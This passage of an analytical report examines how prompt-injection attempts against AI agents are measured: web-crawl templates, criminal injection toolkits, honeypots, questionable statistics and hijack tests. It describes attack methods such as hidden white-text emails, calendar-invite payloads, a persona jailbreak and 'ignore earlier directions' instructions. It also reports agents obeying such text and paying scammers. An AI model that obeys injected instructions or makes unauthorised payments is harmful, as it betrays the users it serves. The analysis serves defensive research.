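On this measure, two texts with eight meaningful words each, seven of them shared, score 7/9, or 0.78, and count as one template. Two texts with five meaningful words each, four of them shared, score 4/6, or 0.67, and count as separate templates. The number of templates therefore depends partly on text length, because a one-word difference can separate short texts but not long ones.

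The analysis produced 363 templates, and 54 of them account for 95% of the instances. Another 144 templates, 40% of the total, appear only once each and together make up less than 1% of the instances.

The wording of the injections in the crawl is clearly repetitive. But the number of times a wording appears is a poor measure of how many people chose it, as five of the ten most widespread templates show.

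| What the template asks for | Instances | Hosts | Share of instances | Share of hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 3,504 | 373 | 23% | 18% |
| A story about a given subject | 1,463 | 2 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Sending the user to another site | 1,262 | 1 | 8% | 0.05% |
| A fixed string, repeated without end | 1,023 | 1,018 | 7% | 50% |
| Treating the page as the authoritative source | 541 | 1 | 4% | 0.05% |

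The story template appears on only two hosts, so it may be a single line in a page layout with a slot for the subject. Five of the ten most common templates appear on one or two hosts each, and together they make up 28% of all instances.

The fixed-string template has the opposite pattern, with almost exactly one instance per host. Its counts almost match those of the X-LLM header, so the two are probably the same text in the same place. If a thousand administrators had each copied the line from a forum, some of them would probably have put it in a different header. The hosts may instead belong to one operator or run the same software. Most of them must have come from Censys and Shodan, since Common Crawl supplied only 285 hosts in total. Those two services find machines mainly by scanning internet addresses, so they can pick up a thousand such servers.

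The random-number template is more likely to have been copied from person to person, because it appears on 373 hosts with about nine instances each. But nobody has shown where the site owners found it.

Counting hosts can also understate the number of people involved. Employers who advertise on the same job board share a host, and Khodayari and colleagues point out that such postings often come from many independent contributors. If the two hosts with the story template were job boards, hundreds of employers could have posted it. An analyst would have to check the posting accounts to find out.

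Distinctive wording is better evidence of copying, as with the long review outlines that Lin found in manuscripts. The most distinctive template in the table, which is several dozen words long, demands that a page be treated as the authoritative source. All 541 instances of it are on one host, so they don't support the copying theory.

The templates also overlap little between data sources. The team found 283 in Common Crawl, 99 in Censys and 18 in Shodan. These add up to 400, so at most 37 of the 363 templates appear in more than one source. If many people were sharing the same texts, more templates should have appeared in multiple sources, although the Censys and Shodan samples are small.

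### What "jailbreak-style" means

Khodayari and colleagues found jailbreak-style language in 43% of instances. This isn't direct evidence that attackers copied public jailbreaks, because the jailbreak label covers any text that tries to suspend a model's constraints, regardless of where the text came from. To assign labels, they wrote a short description of each prompting technique, used a language model to judge whether a text fitted it, accepted any match with a probability above 0.7 and reviewed the labels by hand.

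The label is most common where a forum jailbreak would be surprising. It applies to 90% of the instances that protect personal information and to 596 of the 598 honeypots. Someone who tells AI systems not to reuse a biography may well use jailbreak language, but people don't generally trade privacy notices on jailbreak forums.

Role-play, the technique that made DAN famous, is rare in the crawl. The team's counts add up to at most 594 instances with role-play, or under 4%, and the true number may be lower because an instance with two objectives counts twice. Unit 42 has said that jailbreak personas recur in the injections it sees, so its collection may differ from the crawl in this respect.

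A persona did appear in criminal traffic in the summer of 2026. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) reports that the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI model. The operators of an attack tool mistook it for a real model and sent it their entire working prompt. One part cast the model as a fictional companion so devoted to the operator that refusing would be a betrayal. Another part claimed that reading passwords and keys was ordinary development work. The prompt came with about 74 tools, including some for finding and attacking other people's servers.

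This is good evidence that criminals use persona jailbreaks, but weaker evidence about attacks on deployed agents. The operators wanted a stranger's model to run their own agent and weren't hijacking an existing one. The persona resembles public jailbreaks in style, but the report doesn't trace its wording to any public post. It was also one prompt among more than 127,000 requests to the decoy, most of which were attempts to find models, try stolen keys or locate exposed settings files.

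### What a phrase search can't find

All the large web scans began with a list of phrases. Khodayari and colleagues built theirs from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations, then swapped in alternative verbs, targets and identities. Every instance they found therefore contains wording that is already public or a close variant of it. This would be true even if nine out of ten injections on the web were completely original, because the search would have missed those.

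Suppose a share $p$ of all attempts are copies. A search finds a fraction $r_c$ of the copied attempts and a fraction $r_o$ of the original ones. The share of copies among the attempts it finds is

$$\frac{p\,r_c}{p\,r_c+(1-p)\,r_o}$$

As a made-up example, suppose only 10% of attempts are copies, and the search finds 90% of the copies but only 2% of the originals. Copies would then make up 83% of what it finds. To correct a real scan, researchers would need to know $r_o$, the share of originals it finds, but Khodayari and colleagues say that how much they missed remains an open question.

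News coverage can present search terms as findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* lists four "common triggers" that Forcepoint uncovered. But according to Help Net Security, Forcepoint's systems flagged the pages for containing patterns like these, so Forcepoint could hardly have found anything else.

Data from Tensor Trust suggests that the crawl's search terms affect its results. In the game, 161 of the 3,912 successful attacks, or about 4%, used the strategy that includes telling the model to ignore old instructions, while 99% of instances in the crawl try to override the model's task. The comparison is rough, since the crawl's category is broader and the game's figure covers only attacks that worked. Players also had a reason to drop an override that failed, whereas a site owner may leave one up for years.

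The résumé study by Zhang and colleagues is more useful here because it looked for hidden text rather than particular phrases. Most of the instructions it found combined tricks such as telling the model to ignore earlier instructions, so familiar overrides seem to be common even in a sample that wasn't selected for them. But the study doesn't trace any of them to a public post, and an applicant could have picked up the wording from a news story or a joke.

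Neither the EchoLeak email nor Khan's GitHub issue title used a familiar phrase. Researchers wrote both, so these examples don't show what most attackers do. But the wording that works best against an agent may be the hardest to find with a phrase search.

### How to test for copying

A convincing test would start with attempts collected without searching for particular words. For example, a shop could save everything customers send to its refund assistant in a month and have people read a random sample. Researchers would then compare the attempts in that sample with a dated archive of jailbreak posts, published injections and attack datasets, counting a match only if the public text was older than the attempt.

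The researchers would also need to allow for coincidence, since almost anyone who writes an override will use words like "ignore" and "instructions". Long shared passages and odd spellings are better evidence of copying than a short phrase. To estimate how many matches are chance, the researchers could also compare each attempt with posts published after it. If 30% of attempts matched older posts and 25% matched newer ones, the older matches would be weak evidence of copying. They would have to leave out newer posts that quote real attacks, because security companies regularly publish the attacks they catch.

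The test should also count authors and attempts separately, so that one customer who keeps pasting the same jailbreak doesn't outweigh many who each write their own.

Some of the data already exists. The Tensor Trust dataset has a time and a player ID for every attack, so researchers could trace a wording from its first user to later ones. For web pages, the archived copies that Khodayari and colleagues checked give a rough date for each injection. It would take fairly little work to compare their 54 main templates with jailbreak posts from before those dates, starting with the random-number template.

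Even when an attempt closely matches a public jailbreak, the match might not show what the attacker copied. Both writers may have taken the text from a third person, or a language model may have supplied it to both. This hardly matters to a company that wants to filter familiar wording, because the filter works the same way wherever the text came from, but it matters a great deal to anyone who thinks that taking down a jailbreak site would reduce attacks.

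### Have simple overrides disappeared?

Bordair claims that simple overrides have nearly vanished from 2026 traffic. If so, the phrases that dominate the web scans would be weak evidence of what current attacks look like.

The claim comes from a company with a small and unusual sample. Bordair's founder reports 64 users and 7,400 scans a month in *A crab broke my AI security product. Here's the attack*. Each scan checks one piece of text, and in a working product most of that text should be harmless, so the number of real attacks could easily be a few hundred a month or fewer.

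Much of Bordair's attack data also comes from players. Bordair's *You build AI guards, everyone else tries to break them* explains that every attempt in its free game is used to train the detector. Simple overrides would disappear from such a game even if they stayed common elsewhere, because players stop using what doesn't work. In Tensor Trust in 2023, players likewise moved from direct requests to more elaborate tricks within weeks. Bordair also has a commercial interest in the claim, since a customer who mostly faces simple overrides could rely on a list of forbidden phrases.

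The web scans can't show what share of attempts are simple overrides, but Forcepoint did find the phrases on live pages in April 2026. The archived copies in the crawl study suggest that many such pages may be old. Both findings could be right if people attacking chat products have stopped using the phrases while old text remains on web pages. A detection company with thousands of customers could test this by publishing the share of attempts that are overrides each month, excluding game traffic.

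### Injection tools for sale

In August 2026, several reports said that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, attributes the findings and the price to research published in July by Proofpoint, which sells email security.

The original report, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, describes advertisements on closed criminal forums for tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing instructions for an AI agent. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month.

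Proofpoint shows samples of what the tools produce. One is an email that hides its instruction in white text on a white background. Another is an online advertisement with the instruction in an image description. A third is a calendar invitation that presents its instruction as part of the meeting agenda. Some calendars add invitations automatically, so an assistant that summarises the day's meetings could read the instruction before the victim accepts the invitation.

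At least one of the products seems unfinished. A sample PDF contains an instruction to send out all the user's spreadsheets, but the instruction is in a part of the file that an agent may never read. Proofpoint calls it debatable whether the attack would work.

The advertisements show that somebody thinks there is a market, but not that anyone has bought a tool or used one successfully. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and says it hasn't seen hidden instructions used regularly or at large scale. It suspects that criminals have little reason to switch while tricking people still works so well. Proofpoint sells protection against malicious email, so it has a commercial reason to exaggerate the threat, but its assessment here is cautious.

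Bitsight's forum data is consistent with growing interest. Combined mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, rose by 67% between February and August 2026, while all AI-related discussion on the forums grew by 45%. The 67% figure covers all three topics, so it doesn't measure the growth in discussion of injection alone.

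The samples don't look much like public jailbreaks. They mostly give plain orders to find files and send them somewhere, without a persona or elaborate story. One ends by asking the agent not to let the writer down. If the tools become popular, researchers may find identical injections from hundreds of unrelated criminals, none of whom copied anything from a jailbreak site. A better tool would reword the instruction for each customer, so attempts from the same product might share no template.

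## How many attempts come from each source

Nobody appears to have published the share of prompt-injection attempts that reaches deployed agents through each channel. Existing counts each cover one or two channels. Measuring the shares would require researchers to examine chat messages, uploaded files, emails and retrieved documents in the same systems, over the same period and with the same definition of an attempt.

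The answer would also depend on what the researchers counted as an attempt. Suppose in one day customers type 200 injections into the shop's chat, and the shop's software retrieves a single poisoned review 3,000 times. If the shop counts the texts that people submitted, the review is one of 201 attempts, or 0.5%. If it counts the times its model read an injection, the review is responsible for 3,000 of 3,200, or 94%. A report that doesn't define "attempts" could be using either count.

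### What each observer can see

| Observer | What it can count | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Instructions on public pages | Whether any agent read them; all private channels |
| Security product | Suspicious text in its customers' traffic | Other companies' traffic; channels it doesn't scan |
| Model provider | Text that reaches its models | Instructions no agent fetched; what happened after the reply |
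| Honeypot | Contact from whoever finds the decoy | Attackers who have a particular target |
| Incident list | Cases that somebody disclosed | Attempts that failed or went unnoticed |

A web crawl can show that about eight pages in a million contain an instruction to AI systems, but it can't show how that compares with chat messages, because it doesn't collect them.

Security companies see real traffic, but the design of each company's product determines which part of it they see. Lakera's findings were mostly about messages people typed, while Unit 42's figures came from web pages, where every injection is indirect. A business that used both companies' products could get one report dominated by chat and another with no chat.

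The companies that run the models are in the best position to count attempts from each source, because they receive both the customers' messages and the retrieved documents. They still couldn't tell whether a customer wrote a message or pasted it, and they wouldn't know whether the shop paid the refund. Privacy promises may also limit how much they can read.

Providers have published little data on how many attempts come from each source. OpenAI has described individual attacks, and Google counted instructions in a public web archive, but in those reports neither company broke down attempts against its own products by channel. Even a monthly figure for attempts per million user messages and per million retrieved documents would be more informative than anything published so far.

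### Decoy systems

Some researchers set up honeypots, decoy systems left exposed to record who attacks them. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on decoys that imitated AI infrastructure, including model servers, gateways that pass requests to models, and agent endpoints. Zenity sells security for AI agents and uses the results to write detection rules.

Zenity doesn't say how many of the 10,000 were prompt injections, and none of the attacks it describes is one. Almost 3,000 tried to exploit a flaw in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, to make it send the attacker its master key and its owner's passwords for AI services. Nearly 600 targeted another LiteLLM flaw that lets an outsider run code. These came from only eight internet addresses over six weeks, so the number of attacks is a poor guide to the number of attackers.

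These two campaigns account for about 36% of the total. Zenity also describes attackers who searched for vulnerable servers or used the decoys as free computing power. One attacker ran an AI hacking agent on a decoy to target a French online shop. The roughly 6,400 attempts that Zenity doesn't itemise may or may not include injections.

Unprotected model servers probably attract few injection attempts, because someone who finds one can steal its keys or run their own work on it without tricking the model. Injection is useful against an agent that can do something the attacker can't, such as pay a refund from a shop's account.

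In *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2025), Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research used prompt injection to detect attackers' AI agents. They put deliberately vulnerable servers at ten internet addresses and hid instructions in the welcome message, the output of common commands and some files. An ordinary attack script can't understand these instructions, but an AI agent might follow them and reveal itself. A person might follow them too, so the researchers also measured how fast each reply came. Their own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds.

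Over about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 interaction attempts and detected eight potential AI agents. At least one was probably a person, because its commands were often more than ten seconds apart. The servers may also have missed some agents, since an agent that ignored the hidden text would look like an ordinary script.

Eight in eight million therefore roughly measures how many attackers used AI agents in late 2024 and early 2025. It doesn't measure attempts against deployed agents like the shop's, because the defenders wrote the injections and the targets were the attackers' own agents.

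Another study could count the Palisade traps as real attempts. The researchers made sure their servers appeared in Censys and Shodan, the two search engines that Khodayari and colleagues later used to look for injections. Anyone who searches those services has to separate traps like these from attempts on legitimate agents.

A more useful decoy would imitate the shop's assistant, with a chat box, an email address, a review form and tools that only appear to work. Its design would still affect the results, because a decoy that accepts reviews and emails will collect a different mix of attempts from one with only a chat box. It would also need to receive ordinary customer questions, or a careful attacker might notice that nobody else was using it.

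### Lists of incidents

The largest collection of incidents in this area comes from OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks. For its August 2026 list of risks in applications built on language models, OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. According to Cyber Security News, the incidents came from public vulnerability databases and collections of reports of harm caused by AI.

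Prompt injection wouldn't have made OWASP's top ten LLM risks on raw incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. It kept first place because practitioners voted it the biggest risk, and OWASP gave their vote three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter, as Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains.

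OWASP says fewer successful injections reach a public database because security teams work hard to stop them. Invicti goes further and says the low count means "the defenses are working". That may be part of it, but the count would also be low if serious attacks were rare, or if victims kept quiet or never noticed. The incident data isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Vulnerability databases also don't count attempts. EchoLeak has one entry, and would still have one if a thousand criminals had used it. A customer who tries forty false claims on a refund assistant and fails doesn't produce any. Researchers tend to report new ways into a product, such as a poisoned email, so their reports probably overstate the share of everyday attempts that are indirect.

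SonnyLabs' *The 2025 Prompt Injection Threat Landscape* (2025) describes a 540% rise in valid prompt-injection reports recorded by HackerOne as a "540% surge in attacks". HackerOne runs programmes in which companies pay researchers for finding flaws, so the rise could reflect more researchers looking or more AI products joining the programmes, rather than more attacks.

### The 80% figure

Logan Kelly writes that indirect injection makes up more than 80% of documented attempts, in a blog post for Waxell, which sells software that controls what agents may do. Kelly attributes the figure to a report by the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit whose security guidelines many governments and companies use. Kelly also cites CIS for the findings that documented attempts rose 340% year over year and that 67% of successful attacks went undetected for over 72 hours.

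Kelly says the 340% figure comes from "industry threat intelligence" for the last quarter of 2025. The post doesn't name the companies that supplied it, give the number of attempts or explain what made an attempt "documented". It applies the 80% figure to enterprises but doesn't give a specific period for it.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) doesn't give any of these numbers in its own publicity. Its web page for *Prompt Injections* (2026) calls prompt-injection attacks "likely an increasing threat" to state and local governments, and relies on "open-source reporting", meaning public information, for the claim that attackers are already testing them. Its press release, *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026), describes kinds of attack and recommends precautions but gives no count.

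Help Net Security's independent article *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*, which Kelly cites, also doesn't break down attempts by source. It gives percentages only for how many state technology chiefs said their employees use generative AI. For attacks, it describes individual cases, including the planted prompt in Amazon Q and a demonstration of an email that spreads itself through AI assistants.

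The full white paper could still contain the figures. But a 340% increase would have been an obvious thing to include in a press release about a growing risk, and an organisation that had measured one would hardly need to write "likely".

Kelly is also careless about the source of another figure. The post first says CIS documented that roughly two thirds of enterprise AI deployments have no dedicated prompt filter. Elsewhere, it attributes what looks like the same figure to a VentureBeat survey of 100 technical decision-makers, 34.7% of whom said their organisations had such a defence.

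*State of AI Agent Security 2026* later uses the 340% figure for growth in indirect attempts since 2025, instead of growth in all attempts. If both versions were right and covered roughly the same period, indirect attempts grew at the same rate as attempts overall, so their share of the total stayed the same.

An 80% share for indirect attempts would be hard to reconcile with what Lakera, which screens AI traffic, saw in the same quarter. Lakera's *Q4 2025 Agent Security Trends Report* describes instructions hidden in web pages and files as "early signs of indirect prompt injection becoming mainstream", and eSecurity Planet's *AI Agent Attacks in Q4 2025 Signal New Risks for 2026* also calls them early examples. Lakera would probably have described them differently if four out of five attempts were already indirect. This doesn't refute the 80% figure, because Lakera's customers may not be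 typical and its product may screen more chat than anything else.

Each source's share of "documented attempts" depends heavily on which documents are included. The web crawl, the résumé study, Microsoft's review of links and Lin's search for manuscripts together found roughly 15,600 instructions, all of them indirect by most definitions. Adding the 563,349 attacks that players typed in Tensor Trust lowers the indirect share from 100% to about 3%. Tensor Trust wasn't a deployed agent, but someone compiling industry figures could easily include it, since Lakera's report also mixed game data with customer traffic.

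Nobody can use the 80% figure to compare channels without a list of sources, a count and a definition. People who repeat it should at least stop attributing it to CIS until someone can cite the CIS page where it appears.

### The 55% figure

The claim that indirect injection makes up about 55% of attacks seems to come from *Prompt Injection Statistics 2026* (Elad, 2026), an article SQ Magazine published on 26 March. The article attributes about 45% of attacks to direct injection and "over 55% of observed attacks in 2026" to indirect injection, and later gives the indirect share as 55% to 60%.

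The article doesn't say who observed the attacks, in which systems, or how many there were. Only twelve weeks of the year had passed by then, so the observer would have had to collect and publish the data very quickly. The reference list has Statista twice, then Cisco, OWASP, a US standards agency and a preprint server, but no specific report or paper.

Elad gives two related figures. Indirect attacks supposedly have success rates 20–30% higher than direct ones, and in companies they supposedly account for 62% of successful exploits. If 55% of attacks are indirect and they succeed 1.3 times as often, their share of the successes is

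$$\frac{0.55\times 1.3}{0.55\times 1.3+0.45}\approx 61\%$$

The three figures are therefore consistent with each other. They may come from one dataset, or somebody may have calculated one from the other two.

The article's claim that indirect injection through the web accounts for nearly 40% of all security incidents involving language models also fits badly with outside evidence. If each incident belonged to only one category, a category with 40% of them would rank first or second. In OWASP's collection, all kinds of prompt injection together wouldn't make the top ten. OWASP's list has gaps, but they would have to be enormous to explain the difference.

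Other sites have repeated the 55% without adding evidence. SoftwareSeni gives the same 45/55 split and the same difference in success rates, with no source for either. SoftwareSeni's *The 50 Percent Success Rate* repeats the figure and lists ten types of attack, nine of which get past a filter on user input. The list doesn't show how often attackers use each type, so it isn't evidence for a high indirect share.

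The 55% figure is no more usable than the 80% one, because it isn't based on a sample that anyone can check.

### How false alarms change the shares

Even a company with good data can badly misjudge each channel's share of attempts if it counts its detector's alarms as attempts. Most detector errors occur on harmless text, and channels differ in how much harmless text they carry for each attempt.

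In this example with invented figures, a large shop scans 100,000 customer messages and 20,000 retrieved documents in a day. The messages contain 200 attempts and the documents contain two. The shop's detector catches every attempt and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless text, which makes it much better than any real detector.

| | Messages | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Texts scanned | 100,000 | 20,000 |
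| Real attempts | 200 | 2 |
| False alarms | 100 | 20 |
| All alarms | 300 | 22 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 33% | 91% |

About one in three of the detector's alarms on messages is false, compared with ten in eleven of its alarms on documents. The detector is equally accurate on both, but attempts are rarer in documents (one in 10,000) than in messages (one in 500).

In general, if a share $\pi$ of texts are attempts, and the detector catches a fraction $r$ of them and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of harmless texts, the share of alarms that are real is

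$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

For the documents, $\pi$ is 0.0001 and $f$ is 0.001, so false alarms swamp the real ones even though $r$ is 1.

Documents account for two of the 202 real attempts (1%) but 22 of the 322 alarms (7%). If the shop published its alarms as "detected attempts", it would overstate the share from documents about sevenfold.

The example optimistically assumes the same error rate for both channels. A document is usually longer than a chat message, and a company's files are full of instructions meant for people, such as a request to forward a form to the finance department. The next table shows how the shop's figures change if the detector makes more mistakes on documents and everything else stays the same.

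| Harmless documents wrongly flagged | Document alarms | Documents' share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22 | 7% |
| 1% | 202 | 40% |
| 1.8% | 362 | 55% |
| 6% | 1,202 | 80% |

With an error rate of 1.8%, the shop could report that 55% of attempts come from documents, and with 6% it could report 80%, even though the true share is 1% in every row. There is no evidence that either circulating figure arose this way, but the example shows that a small error rate is enough to produce such figures.

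False alarms can also create an upward trend. If the shop connected its assistant to ten times as many harmless documents and the error rate stayed at 0.1%, document alarms would rise from 22 to 202 without any extra attacks. Companies have been connecting agents to more data, so a rise in alarms isn't good evidence that there are more attackers.

The shop can fix this fairly easily by having somebody read the alarms. The original example has only 322, and a company with millions could read a random sample from each channel. People reviewed the matches in both the crawl study and Google's scan, so false alarms should affect those counts less than they affect a security product's raw alarm counts.

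Missed attempts are harder to correct for because they never set off an alarm that someone could review. The filters that Shah tested on poisoned logs caught at most one of the 32 entries. A detector that catches most typed overrides but few disguised documents would make the share from documents look too small. If the shop's detector had missed both poisoned documents, a random check of 1,000 unflagged documents would still miss both about nine times in ten.

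## Which sources lead agents to harmful actions

Most instructions to AI systems on public web pages are requests for nonsense, and an agent that obeyed one would usually just produce a bad summary. The most common prompt-injection attempts could therefore be among the least harmful.

There are too few confirmed victims to show which sources lead agents to harmful actions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers give models injected text and see what the models do. Attack success rates range from zero to 100%, partly because the tests differ so much.

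### Real web payloads in a summarising test

Khodayari and colleagues randomly chose 100 distinct injected instructions from those they had collected, took one page containing each, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Every model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The team read each response and found that the model had followed the injected instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%.

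| Models | Runs | Followed the instruction | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) | 4.8% |
| Medium open | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) | 20.7% |
| Large open | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) | 13.8% |
| Closed | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 25.1% |

In six runs, a model identified an injected instruction and obeyed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

The page format made a large difference. Plain text is the page with its HTML stripped out, a snapshot describes the page as a browser renders it, and a raw response is everything the server sent, including headers. The last column below excludes runs that ended in an error.

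| Format | Followed | Ended in an error | Followed, errors left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Stripping the markup removes the signs that somebody hid the text. A model reading HTML can detect that a line is inside a comment or styled to be invisible, but in plain text the same line sits between ordinary paragraphs and looks like the page's author wrote it for readers.

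HTML and raw responses are also much longer, and some exceeded a model's context window, the limit on how much text it can take in. These failed runs still count as ones in which the model didn't follow the instruction, even though it didn't resist anything. Excluding them changes the rates only slightly, but that correction is probably too small. Small models struggle most with long inputs and are also the most likely to obey, so the runs that finished include fewer of them.

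The 0.6% for closed models is an average over all four formats. All five of their failures were on plain text, where they followed the instruction in about 2.5% of runs, compared with 8% for small models. A developer who strips pages down to plain text to save money on a closed model can expect a rate closer to 2.5%.

The test can't show that anyone could take over an agent, because the models had no tools. A model that read a command to delete files could at most write about it. The team acknowledges that an agent with a real task might be more or less likely to obey than a model writing a summary. The test also counted each wording once, whether it came from one page or thousands, so 1.6% isn't the chance that a randomly chosen injected page works.

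### Two scams aimed at agents

Zscaler's July 2026 study tests conditions closer to a real attack. It describes two scams on live websites, both with hidden instructions for AI agents, and tests them on an agent that could browse the web. In one test, the agent could also make payments.

The first site poses as the documentation for a Python library, a package of ready-made code, but the library is fake. The scammers filled the page with phrases developers search for when they have trouble installing a package, which pushed it to the top of the search results for the library's name. An agent looking for help with the library would probably open it.

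An agent would need a reason to look for a library that doesn't exist. The scammers may provide that reason through GitHub, where they have ten repositories that link to similar sites. The bait on the other sites includes restaurant bookings, sneaker sales and visa applications. The repositories are better evidence of an organised operation than the shared PayPal account described earlier, which connected only two sites.

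A scam page contains hidden text claiming that a coding error will go away once the developer buys a $3 licence. The claim appears in a block positioned off the screen and again in the page's structured data for search engines, which Zscaler thinks some agents may trust more than ordinary text. The page accepts cards and cryptocurrency, and it displays a fake licence key after a cryptocurrency payment, so an agent might treat the problem as solved.

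Zscaler tested the page with 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. Four of them paid: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent had instructions to work independently and choose its own tools, and Zscaler deliberately gave it no spending limit.

Four in 26, or 15%, is the share of models rather than attempts. Zscaler doesn't say how many times it ran each model. If it ran each one once, a model that pays one time in five would usually have looked safe.

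The second site imitates DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and uses a similar web address. Its creators filled the page title and metadata with terms such as "DeBank Login" to attract search traffic, and falsely named the real company as the publisher. They also hid instructions near the bottom of the page for AI models to ignore earlier directions, rank the site first for DeBank searches and treat it as the official one.

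For this site, Zscaler removed the payment tools and asked the agent which addresses it could trust for DeBank.

| What the agent received | Models fooled, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| The fake site and the genuine one | None |
| The fake site and other web sources, without the genuine one | GPT-5.4 |
| The fake site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Zscaler concludes that a known-good reference helps. This is plausible, since a model with both sites can compare them, but the evidence is weak because the number of models that failed fell only from one in 26 to none. GPT-5.4 also failed with the extra sources and apparently passed without them, which suggests that chance played a part.

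Zscaler doesn't report testing either page with the hidden text removed. The fake documentation shows the same payment options to human visitors, so an agent might have paid after reading only the visible part. The study shows that some agents fall for these scams, but not how much the injections contributed.

OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its incident database, says the campaigns caused financial losses, but Zscaler doesn't report any losses by agents. The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount the page requests, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks.

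### What developers report

AI developers publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports they release with new models. In OpenAI's recent results, indirect attacks succeed far more often than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in an August update, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks and about 0.05% of direct ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol as 97.13% robustness to indirect attacks and 99.99% to direct ones, or failure rates of 2.87% and 0.01%. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Sol.

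The smaller models Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%) did slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol on indirect attacks. Small models were the weakest in the summarising test, but a company can evidently train a cheaper model to resist injection about as well as its flagship.

Attacks succeeded more often with repeated tries in a test that Anthropic developed with the security company Gray Swan and two government institutes. The test covers 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer control, with 1,130 attacks. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator that relayed Anthropic's figures, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded on a single try in 0.2% of cases and within 15 tries in 2.0%. For the older Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%.

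If every try had the same independent chance $p$ of working, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries would be

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The next table compares this formula with the published results. The Opus 4.5 figures can't be compared directly with the other two because they come from an earlier Gray Swan test, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

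| Model | One try | Number of tries | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates every time, and by far the most at 100 tries. Attacks probably succeed within a few tries in some scenarios and keep failing in others, however often the attacker tries. For a company with one agent, the average matters less than whether its own setup resembles the scenarios where attacks succeed quickly.

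How well a model resists prompt injection can depend on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's safeguards lowered the 78.6% only to 57.1%.

Safeguards helped much more in some browser tests. According to *Anthropic Published a 31.5% Hijack Rate*, attacks on Anthropic's browser agent with Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. The improvement over Opus 4.8 was half a percentage point if that test included safeguards, and 31.5 points if it didn't.

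Developers choose and run most of these tests themselves. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which it says it funds itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best injection result, with attackers compromising it 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The choice of model can therefore matter more than the channel an attack comes through.

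### Nine models in a simulated bank

In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested agents in the banking part of AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which an agent handles a user's account through tools. They combined 16 ordinary tasks with nine attacker goals and four styles of injection, giving 576 scenarios. The injected text arrived in the results of the agent's own tool calls, for example in a note attached to a transaction.

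All nine models were open and had between 4 and 32 billion parameters. The attacks hijacked the most resistant model, Qwen3-14B, in 82% of scenarios, and three others in every scenario. Most of the hijacked agents complied as soon as they read the injection. For one model, the researchers searched the agent's written reasoning for words such as "suspicious" and found clear resistance in only about 6% of hijacked runs.

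Zhu and colleagues also tried six common defences, including warnings in the prompt, keyword filters and a second model acting as judge, but these made little difference. The sandwich method, which repeats the user's request after the retrieved text, raised Qwen3-14B's hijack rate by about one percentage point.

These results are alarming for anyone who runs a small open model with access to money. They are much weaker evidence about current closed models, which the team didn't test.

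### Why crafted attacks work more often

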